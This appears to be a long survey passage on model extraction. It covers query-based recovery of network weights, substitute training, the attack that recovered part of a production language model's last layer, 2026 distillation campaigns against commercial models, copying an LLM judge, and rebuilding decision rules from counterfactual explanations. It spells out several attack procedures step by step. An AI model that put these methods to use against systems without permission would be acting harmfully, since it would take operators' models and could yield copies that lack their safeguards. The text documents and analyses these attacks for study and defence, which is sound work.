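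With both problems fixed, Liu and colleagues copied networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each, using only queries and a known architecture. Copying one of them, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, took about 930 million queries and 19.5 hours. They recovered 99.9% of the weights that could affect the output, but the missing weights affected the output on about 27% of inputs. The two figures differ so much because most of the weights are in the first layer, while a single missing weight in a later layer can affect the output on many inputs. On a network with sixteen units per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

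### When the target returns only labels

An outsider who sees only labels can still find the decision boundary, which usually bends where it crosses a unit's switching point. By tracing the lender's boundary, an outsider would find the bend at an income of 4 and debts of 4. One bend isn't enough to recover the unit's weights, because labels don't show how steeply the score changes on either side. The attacks therefore collect many bends along the boundary, group those that come from the same unit, and look for weights that fit the whole group.

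*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes an early version of the attack, which copied only networks with very few hidden units. Copying one untrained network with 512 inputs, two hidden units and 1,029 parameters took about 670,000 queries. The number of computing steps grows faster than 2^(n²) for n units, so a network with ten units would require more than 2^100 steps.

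Later that year, Carlini and different co-authors published the first polynomial-time attack of this kind in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024). They demonstrated its parts on an image classifier with about a million parameters, but left a complete attack from labels alone to future work. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, explain that the code for the trained classifier found the network's signs by reading its internal values, which no outsider could do. A later demonstration used only labels, but on an artificial network whose specially arranged weights made the signs much easier to find.

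An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), questions whether the work grows polynomially. A unit that is on for almost every input rarely switches, so the number of queries needed to observe a switch can grow exponentially with the network's depth. The paper proposes recovering such a unit's weights from the switching points of the next layer.

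Ito and colleagues then made what they believe are the first complete copies of trained deep networks from labels alone. They worked out the signs from bends they had already collected, without further queries. Their four targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and they recovered every unit except those that were never or almost never on. On 100,000 random-noise inputs, the copies agreed with the targets 98.5% to 100% of the time, but this doesn't show how often they would agree on real images.

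| Attack | Hidden layers of the target | Target returns | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 1 layer of 128 units | Raw output | 3 million | Output error below 0.0000001 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Layers of 40 and 20 units | Raw output | 370,000 | Output error below 0.000000000001 |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025 | 8 layers of 8 units | Raw output | 930 million | No missing weights for 73% of inputs |
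| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 4 layers of 16 units | Label | 5.3 billion | 98.5% fidelity on random inputs |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 6 layers of 16 units | Label | 106 billion | 99.9% fidelity on random inputs |

The target in the last row has only about 14,000 parameters, but copying it would cost more than $10 million at the $0.0001 per prediction that Amazon charged in 2016. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the grouping of bends by several orders of magnitude. This saves computing time but would do little to lower the cost of queries, because nearly all the queries in Ito and colleagues' attack went into collecting the bends.

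### Which networks remain out of reach

Most attacks that recover a network's weights assume that the outsider knows its architecture, which operators seldom disclose. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed this assumption for small convolutional networks, which scan an image by applying the same small grid of weights at every position. The zeros in the recovered weights show the size of the grid and how far it moves at each step. The attack recovered the architecture and weights of one network with two convolutional layers from its raw outputs, using about 1.5 million queries and taking under three minutes.

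These attacks still require units with a sharp switching point, so they fail on networks that use smooth functions such as the sigmoid. The outsider must be able to submit any numbers, including pairs of inputs that differ by tiny amounts, and the target must compute its answers very precisely. The attacks have produced complete copies only of small, shallow or narrow networks. They cannot yet copy large image classifiers or large language models, though outsiders copy language models by other means.

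A network that scores people on a few features could be small enough to copy. Carlini and colleagues copied a network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of ten units using about 65,000 queries. But the same attack on a network that scores applicants would require its operator to return very precise scores and answer tens of thousands of made-up applications. It wouldn't work on a lender that answers only genuine applications, and only with "approve" or "deny".

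### Training a substitute

To train a substitute, the outsider repeats a simple loop:

1. Choose a batch of inputs.
2. Query the target and record its answers.
3. Train a network on all the answers collected so far.
4. Use that network to decide which inputs to try next, and return to the second step.

Zhao and colleagues note that attackers can use earlier answers to choose more informative queries, and so need fewer in total. Some attacks instead send all their queries in one batch. In practice, attacks differ mainly in where their inputs come from.

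The outsider may start with a small seed set of realistic inputs and add synthetic ones. In a method Papernot and colleagues published in 2017, she trains a rough copy on the seed set, then shifts each input slightly in the direction that changes the copy's answer fastest. The shifted inputs tend to be closer to the copy's decision boundary, and the target's answers to them show where that boundary is wrong.

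The Knockoff Nets attack uses public images that can be unrelated to the target's task. For instance, an outsider can send photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection, to a classifier of bird species. The classifier assigns probabilities to bird species even when the photograph shows a truck, and the outsider trains the copy on those probabilities.

ActiveThief also draws on public data, but it selects which inputs to use. It can pick the inputs the current copy is least certain about, much as Tramèr and colleagues did with random inputs for logistic regressions. This is a form of active learning, in which the learning algorithm selects the cases to be labelled.

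Data-free extraction starts without any real inputs. The outsider trains a second network, called a generator, to produce inputs for which the copy and the target give different outputs, and then trains the copy on the target's outputs for those inputs. This takes far more queries than extraction with real inputs because the generator's early inputs are close to noise.

### Why realistic data matters so much

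These methods differ in their inputs, selection rules and budgets, so it is hard to tell why one outperforms another. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the causes in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*. They gave attackers different shares of the target's own training data as a stand-in for realistic data, and let some of them add queries from other sources. One target sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories. The other, trained on the MNLI dataset, judged how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other.

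The table shows what attackers achieved with realistic data alone. The figures are several years old and come from small research benchmarks, so they are useful mainly for comparison with each other. Shafran and colleagues reported accuracy but not fidelity, so the last column gives the range in which fidelity must lie if the copy and the target were measured on the same test cases.

| Target | Queries | Copy's accuracy | Target's accuracy | Possible fidelity |
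|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% of the training data | 79.2% | 95.5% | 75% to 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% of the training data | 92.1% | 95.5% | 88% to 97% |
| MNLI | 10% of the training data | 77.9% | 83.6% | 61% to 94% |
| MNLI | 50% of the training data | 81.9% | 83.6% | 66% to 98% |

Adding unrealistic queries helped most when attackers had little training data. On CIFAR-10, it improved accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training data, but by no more than 1.4% for an attacker with half of it. Random images and random text did much worse than other sources of queries. Data-free extraction succeeded on CIFAR-10, but with a budget of 20 million queries.

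Shafran and colleagues then altered the targets to give plausible but false answers to inputs unlike their training data. The copies' accuracy fell close to that of a copy made without the extra queries, or below it. The effect was weaker for some of the text queries, which were more like the real data. The experiment suggests that unrelated inputs help only when the target's behaviour on them carries over to the inputs that matter.

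The results differ for simple models, where choosing queries well reduced the number needed from about a thousand to about ten. An example from Shafran and colleagues helps explain why. If a decision boundary is a straight line through a known point, queries anywhere along it reveal the whole line, whether or not they resemble real cases. If the boundary runs in a different direction in each region, the outsider has to query every region or know which ones matter. A neural network can have a great many regions, and they estimate that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of resembling the CIFAR-10 data. However, their main experiments compare sources of inputs, so they provide less evidence about how much an outsider who already has realistic cases can gain by choosing carefully among them.

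Later work supports this, including Oliynyk and colleagues' finding that attacks without real data use many queries. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave the substitute a different kind of head start by building it from partly recovered weights before training it on labels. Their copies of two CIFAR-10 networks agreed with the targets on 56% and 58% of inputs, and did better on three measures than copies trained in the ordinary way on the targets' answers. But the researchers used the targets' internal values to recover the weights, so the result does not show what an outsider could do.

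### Who has realistic data

This finding makes theft less attractive to a competitor. Realistic data is often the expensive part of building a model, and a competitor who already has it may not gain much from the target. In Shafran and colleagues' experiments, copies reached nearly the same accuracy whether they were trained on the target's full probabilities, on its labels alone, or on the true answers. Shafran and colleagues describe the target as a "labeling oracle", a service that attaches labels to data the attacker already has. Human annotators could label the CIFAR-10 images for $2,000 to $2,400, so data-free extraction with 20 million queries would save money only if each query cost less than about $0.00012. Labels from the target may still save money where expert labels are expensive, as in medicine.

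A thousand loan applicants who pool their applications have a thousand realistic inputs, each already paired with the lender's answer. Records of who actually repaid would be a poor replacement for those answers, because the applicants need fidelity, meaning a copy that matches the lender's model even where that model is wrong.

Their data is still likely to be worse than the data in the experiments, which was a random sample of the target's own training set. People the lender refused have more reason to join such an effort, so the members are not a random sample. If every member had debts above 4, the group could learn the part of the lender's boundary beyond the bend but nothing about the part before it.

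The advantage may also be smaller for models with few features. Many made-up pairs of income and debts could describe a real person, so an outsider can invent realistic applications to the two-feature lender without any data. Random grids of pixels, by contrast, almost never look like photographs. Inventing applications gets harder as the form grows, because entries such as age, years of employment and length of credit history have to be consistent with each other.

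### Why an accurate substitute can misjudge an individual

The copies that Shafran and colleagues trained on true answers, using nothing from the target, were about as accurate as the others. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a copy reproduces the target's mistakes. Even the best copy in the CIFAR-10 table could give a different answer from its target on as many as 12% of images.

Training on the target's answers brings the copy closer to the target, but it minimizes average error and can leave errors for small groups. Suppose that 1,000 applicants pool their decisions, and only 20 of them have debts above 4. A copy that misses the bend and keeps the lender's old straight line will be right for at least 98% of the applicants. But it predicts that an income of 5 is enough for an applicant with debts of 6, when the lender now requires an income of 6. If she relies on this prediction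 and raises her income to 5.2, the lender will still refuse her. Choosing queries by the copy's uncertainty doesn't always expose such an error, because the copy can be wrong even where its uncertainty is low.

A copy with high fidelity on test inputs may still differ from the original on other inputs. Biswas and colleagues copied small artificial networks with 98.9% to 99.9% agreement on 5,000 inputs they had set aside, and found that agreement could be high even when the method got more of the signs wrong. Such a copy may be good enough for inputs like those in the test, but these may not include the changes an applicant is considering.

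## Copying a large language model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, returns text instead of a decision. It can have billions of parameters, and the attacks on ReLU networks don't work on it, partly because an outsider can't change a word by a tiny amount as she can a number. But by training another model on its answers, she can copy its behaviour on a single task, such as grading, or more general skills, such as programming. Recovering the weights is much harder, and the best-known attack recovers only one layer.

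### Recovering the last layer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Meta's LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has about 100,000.

The model computes all of these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state, which represents the text so far. The length of this list is the model's hidden width, which ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 in the LLaMA models. The last layer is a single multiplication:

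scores = W × hidden state

W is a table of weights with one row per token and one column per number in the hidden state. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this step to find the width of W and most of the information in it.

A toy model with three tokens and a hidden width of 2 shows how an attacker can work out the hidden width from the scores. If the hidden state is (a, b), the three scores are a, b and a + b. One prompt produces the scores (1, 0, 1) and another produces (0, 1, 1). A third produces (2, 3, 5), which is twice the first answer plus three times the second. Every further answer will also be a mixture of the first two, because the third score is always the sum of the others. The number of independent answers is therefore 2, the same as the hidden width.

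On a real model, the attack has three steps:

1. Send more random prompts than the model's likely width, and record all the scores for each.
2. Count the independent answers. Rounding errors make every answer look slightly independent, so the researchers used singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the directions in which the answers vary and how much they vary in each. The variation drops sharply after the last real direction. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.
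3. Keep the real directions. Together they form a table equal to W × G, where G is an unknown square table of numbers.

The outsider therefore knows W only up to a linear transformation. An opposite change in the hidden state can cancel a change to W, just as a change elsewhere in a model can cancel a change in the scale of a ReLU unit's weights. Carlini and colleagues prove that for standard language models, nobody can recover W exactly from the scores.

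The method found the right width, give or take one, for five of the six open models it was tested on. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, apparently because that model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

No commercial service they knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of chosen tokens by a set amount, and the two features together were enough to work out the rest. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models:

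| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the layer itself only for ada and babbage, then deleted the data.

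OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities would not have been enough, because a version of the attack that used only the chosen token still worked as long as customers could adjust the scores. That version needed 3.7 queries per score instead of a quarter of a query.

The attack leaves nearly all of the model unknown. In LLaMA 7B, W would hold about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total, and in LLaMA 65B about 0.4%. The other layers turn a text into a hidden state. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract them, and no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer. A job applicant could not estimate her chances from the width of the model that screens her application.

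### Distillation from a service

Most copying of language models relies on their outputs rather than their weights. In Senate testimony, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described distillation as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. The procedure resembles training a substitute for an image classifier, except that the copy usually starts out as a capable language model. A competitor picks a skill its model lacks, writes prompts that require that skill, and trains its model on the target's answers. The competitor can also have the target grade the copy's attempts, then train the copy on those grades.

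Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distil a rival's model without permission.

Distillation can produce a useful competing model that does not faithfully replicate the target. The prompts cover little beyond the skills the competitor wants. Most questions also have many acceptable answers, and the target may word its answer differently each time, so there is often no single reply to match. The competitor's model is also shaped by its earlier training, and perhaps by what it learned from several other companies' models. Like the rival lender, the competitor has no reason to preserve the target's mistakes. Data-free extraction of a small image classifier took 20 million queries in the experiments by Shafran and colleagues,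 more than the roughly 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to three companies' campaigns combined. An exchange with Claude carries far more information than an image label, but 16 million exchanges still seem too few to determine everything Claude would do.

Of the differences between a copy and the original model, the laboratories worry most about missing safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that an outsider can replicate a model's core capabilities without necessarily replicating its safety measures. Anthropic considers distilled models unlikely to keep those measures. This is plausible, since a training set of programming answers contains few refusals to help with weapons, but Anthropic's post gives no test of it.

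How much the competitor learns depends on what the service returns, as it does with the lender's labels and confidence scores. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarizes an OpenAI experiment in which student models trained on the exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work than students trained on summaries of it. OpenAI now shows customers only summaries. The experiment compares two kinds of training data, so it doesn't measure how much a student gains from distillation itself.

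### Copying a single kind of judgement

A narrow function should be easier to copy faithfully. The test most relevant to people judged by models involves language models used as judges. Developers often have one model grade another's answers. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied this grading ability from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, seeing only the verdicts.

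A judge can score one answer, compare two, or rank a whole list, but copying each ability separately would take many more queries. Sun and colleagues found that comparisons derived from a judge's scores matched its direct comparisons 88.7% of the time on average, and derived rankings matched about as well. They therefore asked only for scores and derived the rest. Ten scored answers to one question yield 45 comparisons without further queries. Sun and colleagues favoured inputs that differed from one another, that the current copy was uncertain about, or that might reveal a bias in the judge.

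The highest results across several targets and datasets were 73.3% on scores, 87.0% on comparisons and 71.6% on rankings. Sun and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but they are closer to fidelity, because the aim was to reproduce the target's judgements. Guessing would get about half the comparisons right if there were no ties. But a judge's scores and direct comparisons don't always agree, so even a copy that reproduced every score would get some comparisons wrong. Sun and colleagues compare attacks at about 300 and about 2,000 queries, which are small budgets for this field.

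If an employer scores job applications with a commercially available language model, an applicant may not need a copy, because she can pay to run her application through the same model. She would still lack the employer's prompt, which contains the scoring criteria. Sun and colleagues note that the verdicts of language models used as judges can also depend on the prompt's wording, the order of the answers and chance. An applicant who writes her own prompt could therefore get a very different score from the one the employer sees.

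### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

The distillation that made news in 2026 was on a much larger scale. On 12 February, OpenAI told US lawmakers that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, as The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said the companies were trying to copy Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and the use of software tools.

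Anthropic later reported larger figures. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, describes a letter from Anthropic to US senators about Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. A longer Anthropic report, published on 10 September, covered seven laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Those exchanges may overlap with the ones counted in the letter.

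| Disclosed in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million exchanges, 25,000 accounts |
| September | Anthropic | Alibaba | 151 million exchanges |
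| September | OpenAI | Moonshot AI, for part of the activity | 16,000 prompts in two days, 15,000 users in all |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September. The campaign began in early July and targeted the model's protected reasoning. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that 4,000 users sent the 16,000 prompts on 24 and 25 July, and that OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July. Four prompts per user is far below Anthropic's average, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of how much anyone copied. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether all the activity was connected.

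OpenAI's later post *Combatting adversarial distillation*, dated 20 November, treats the problem mainly as a safety issue. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that the company had been banning thousands of accounts a week, and at times tens of thousands.

The US government had meanwhile made the broadest accusation. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes distillation as the "critical core" of their model development and says the Chinese government likely knew about it. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure leaves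 out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both American models came out after that period. DeepSeek released the original R1 in early 2025, so neither could have been used to train it. The agencies may be referring to later versions of the DeepSeek models.

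The public also has to take much of the attribution on trust. In its February post, Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and timing that matched MiniMax's product plans. The post does not include the evidence itself. Johnson found no technical evidence in OpenAI's post for the link to Moonshot, and OpenAI declined to share more, citing security. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for controls on chip exports. The accusations may still be true, and several accusers reached similar conclusions, though they may have shared information.

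### How much distillation explains

China's commerce ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to 财新网's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练* (2026). In July, when the dispute centred on Moonshot's new Kimi K3 model, China insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

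Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, denied in an interview that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to new architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Moonshot says the structural changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor. This doesn't rule out distillation, since a company can design a better architecture and also train it on a rival's answers.

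Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, answered the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who had accused the company of drawing on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Xia wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic had first launched Fable on 9 June and restored access to it on 1 July. Fifteen days is far too short to train such a model from scratch, but a developer could do most of the training beforehand and use a rival's answers only in the last stage.

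Outside opinion was sceptical of the claim about K3. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to the model's technical innovations. 李 reports that even Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and criticized K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that distillation is an industry standard and that using closed services for it is a grey area. Olmo learned from a mix of open and closed models, and Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese ones. Lambert adds that Elon Musk's xAI has distilled from OpenAI. If he is right, distillation is too common to explain by itself why some companies do better than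 others.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) takes the threat more seriously. It argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil, just as AI begins to speed up its own development. That could be true even if distillation explains only part of any one model's performance. Anthropic says Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, which is a milder claim than the agencies' "critical core".

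The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model learned from them. According to Anthropic's February figures, DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the total, but 150,000 well-chosen answers might teach a model more than millions of repetitive ones. A better test would be to compare a model trained with the American answers to the same model trained without them, but only the accused companies could do this.

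### How this differs from copying by affected people

These companies are thieves in the sense that Jagielski and colleagues use, which is not a legal judgment, and they care little which model they copy. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A loan applicant can't switch targets like that, because she needs a copy of the model her own lender uses.

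An applicant also needs far fewer answers than someone copying a large language model. Three confidence scores reveal the invented lender's whole rule, and many applicants will see only the decision on their own application. Defences designed to detect thousands of accounts asking similar questions may therefore miss her, although a large group of applicants who coordinated their queries might look much like a distillation campaign.

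The losses also fall on different people. When distillation succeeds, the operator loses customers and part of the return on its research, and if the copy lacks safeguards, the public may bear some of the risk. Users of the copying company can also lose out. Anthropic's September report accuses some of the laboratories of sending their own users' conversations to Claude. An applicant who learns a lender's rule takes no customers from the lender. If she pays off debts and then repays the loan, the lender gains a good borrower, but it loses money if she only makes her finances look better and then defaults. If her copy of the rule is wrong, she bears the loss herself, because she has rearranged her finances for a loan she still won't get.

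## Reconstructing a decision rule without free queries

Most of the procedures described so far rely on invented cases. A loan applicant can't send her lender a hundred made-up applications, and someone claiming a public benefit submits one claim, about her own circumstances. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) note in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* that even an honest application for a credit card can lower the applicant's credit score.

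People who cannot query a model freely can instead use any explanation the operator attaches to a decision, and they can pool the decisions they receive with other people's.

### What one explanation reveals

The invented lender refuses an applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 4. The refusal alone rules out only those rules that would have approved her. Now suppose the lender adds a counterfactual explanation: the nearest application it would have approved has an income of 3.8 and debts of 3.6. If she knows that the rule is linear and that "nearest" means ordinary straight-line distance, she can work out the whole decision boundary:

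1. Subtract her own figures from those in the explanation. Income rises by 0.8 and debts fall by 0.4.
2. The shortest path from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle, so the changes are in the same ratio as the weights. The ratio of 0.8 to −0.4 is the same as 1 to −0.5.
3. The suggested application is on the boundary, so 3.8 − 0.5 × 3.6 + b = 0, which makes b equal to −2.

If the lender explained the decision by changing only her debts, she would learn that debts of 2 would have been enough. This may be more useful to her if she can't raise her income, but it reveals only one point on the boundary, and many lines pass through one point. She needs a second explanation, which could be someone else's. If the lender tells an applicant with an income of 5 and debts of 8 that debts of 6 would have been enough, she and that applicant can combine their points to draw the line.

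Knowing that the suggested application is the nearest one the lender would accept helps her even when the rule isn't linear. It is about 0.89 away from hers, so the lender must refuse every application closer than that. One with an income of 3.5 and debts of 3.5 is only 0.71 away, so she can be sure it would be refused, whatever type of model the lender uses.

She can also misread an explanation. Suppose the lender treats a change of 2 in debts as equal to a change of 1 in income. The nearest approved application then has an income of 3.5 and debts of 3. If she assumes ordinary distance, she will conclude that debts count twice as much as income, when they count half as much. For someone with debts of 2, her copy would require an income of 1.5, while the lender requires 3. Rounding can also mislead her. If the lender rounds its original explanation to whole thousands, it suggests an income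 of 4 and debts of 4, so debts seem not to matter.

### How many explanations a linear rule needs

Otto and colleagues prove how many answers are enough to recover a linear rule exactly. With a smooth measure of distance, such as straight-line distance, one counterfactual explanation gives the boundary. Other measures have corners, where the direction of the change no longer determines the weights. One such measure is the sum of all the changes. With this measure, an operator can always find a nearest case by changing a single feature. For the applicant above, that feature would be her income, since a unit of income moves the score more than a unit of debts.

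They also consider robust counterfactuals, which an operator places far enough inside the approved region that a small change in the applicant's figures won't undo the approval. These don't lie on the boundary, so the outsider needs extra labels to find it. The last column of the table gives the bounds for a form with 20 features.

| Type of explanation | Distance | Answers for d features | Answers for 20 features |
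|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | Straight-line | 1 | 1 |
| Nearest counterfactual | Sum of changes | d + 1 | 21 |
| Robust counterfactual | Straight-line | 1, plus 1 label | 2 |
| Robust counterfactual | Sum of changes | d + 1, plus d + 1 labels | 42 |

The proofs assume that features can take any value, that the explanation is exactly the nearest case, and that the outsider knows the distance measure and the size of the safety margin. For the larger numbers, the outsider must also be able to choose which cases to ask about. Twenty-one refused applicants might do as well as 21 chosen cases, but only if their explanations don't repeat one another.

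### Gradients as explanations

Some explanation tools report gradients, which measure how fast the model's output changes with small changes in each feature. Image tools often display them as a heat map of the pixels that mattered to the output. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed that one gradient can reveal a linear model.

For the refused applicant, the lender's confidence in approval is p = 0.269. The gradient of p is 0.197 for income and −0.098 for debts. Dividing both by p × (1 − p), which is 0.197, gives the weights 1 and −0.5. Her confidence score also shows that z is −1, which, together with her income and debts, gives a constant of −2. One answer about her real application is therefore enough to recover the whole formula, including the scale, which she couldn't recover from labels alone.

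Networks take more queries to reconstruct. Milli and colleagues prove that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer of h units, the number of gradient queries needed grows roughly as h × log h and doesn't depend on the number of inputs, provided that no unit's weights are a combination of the others'. In their experiments, a copy of one digit-recognition network trained on both predictions and gradients reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained on predictions alone needed 1,000 queries. Using gradients also reduced the number of queries about a hundredfold for a similar network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, but only tenfold for two larger networks. Averaging the gradients around each input, as some tools do to make the heat map clearer, offered practically no protection.

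The comparison makes gradients look a little better than they are, because each one contains a number for every input. A digit image has 784 pixels, so ten gradients contain thousands of numbers. But for an applicant, the number of answers is what matters. A refusal letter that only names "high debts" as the main reason is much less informative than a gradient, because it ranks the features without giving their weights.

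### Rebuilding a tree from counterfactuals

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* introduces a method, the Tree Reconstruction Attack, that recovers every decision of a tree or random forest. It asks about the middle of a region, uses the counterfactual to cut the region in two, and repeats this on each part. The lender's three-leaf tree refuses incomes below 3, approves higher incomes with debts of at most 4, and refuses the rest. With both features between 0 and 10, the attack would go like this:

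1. Ask about an income of 5 and debts of 5. The lender refuses, and the nearest approved application has debts of 4. Cut the region at debts of 4.
2. Ask about the middle of the lower part, an income of 5 and debts of 2. The lender approves, and the nearest refused application within that part has an income just below 3. Cut there.
3. Ask about the middle of each of the three remaining parts. None of them contains an application with the other decision, so each part gets a single label.

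The attack has recovered the whole rule in five queries. With one threshold on each of two features, it needs at most seven. With one threshold on each of ten features, it can need as many as 2,047, while somebody who already knew the tree could verify it with 21. The paper proves that no method that divides the input space in this way can guarantee a better ratio of extraction queries to verification queries. In experiments on trees trained on census and criminal-justice data, the attack still used orders of magnitude fewer queries than the path-finding method of Tramèr and colleagues, and it didn't need leaf identifiers.

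These queries are harder for an applicant to make than ordinary ones, because the service has to accept invented cases, find the exact nearest counterfactual, and restrict its search to a region that the outsider names. The result shows a risk for operators who offer explanations through an open interface, but a person with one refusal letter gets only one cut.

### Training a copy on explanations

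For neural networks, the usual approach is to add the counterfactuals to the copy's training data. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) queried networks trained on three public datasets and took one counterfactual for each query. They compared copies trained with these counterfactuals to copies trained on labels alone.

| Dataset | Fidelity from labels alone | With 100 explained queries | With 1,000 explained queries |
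|---|---|---|---|
| Income, US census | 81.3% (8,059 queries) | 89.0% | 94.2% |
| Reoffending, Florida | 71.4% (1,192 queries) | 87.1% | 92.9% |
| Credit card default, Taiwan | 88.5% (4,948 queries) | 97.1% | 98.6% |

The gap probably overstates the label-only copy's disadvantage. When Aïvodji and colleagues tried other network designs on the Florida data, that copy's fidelity rose from 71.4% to 85.0%, so the first design was a weak basis for comparison. The 97% fidelity after 100 queries on the credit card data also suggests that most of those cases were easy.

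Realistic inputs improved fidelity here too. With 1,000 queries on the census data, fidelity was about 93% when the outsider knew how common each value of each feature was, and about 85% when she drew inputs evenly from the whole input space.

Applicants who pool their explanations have realistic inputs, but operators usually explain only refusals. A standard learning method treats the counterfactual as an ordinary approved case and puts the boundary somewhere between it and the refused one. The real boundary is right next to the counterfactual, so the copy is too lenient. In the lender's case, the copy might put the boundary halfway between the original application and the suggested one, and so approve an income of 3.5 with debts of 3.8, which the lender refuses.

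Dissanayake and Dutta correct this with a training rule that penalizes the copy only if its confidence in approving a counterfactual is below 0.5. They tested the rule on small networks with 400 queries, receiving counterfactuals only for refusals. Average fidelity on realistic test cases rose from 91% to 94% on the census data, from 92% to 96% on the Florida data, from 89% to 99% on credit card defaults, and from 91% to 96% on home-loan applicants.

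They also prove that the right angle in the lender example holds for any smooth boundary, so an exact nearest counterfactual always shows which way the boundary runs at that point. Reconstructing the whole boundary can still take an enormous number of these points. If the approved region has no dents, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(d−1)) for n random queries and d features. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many queries with three features, but about a thousand times as many with 21.

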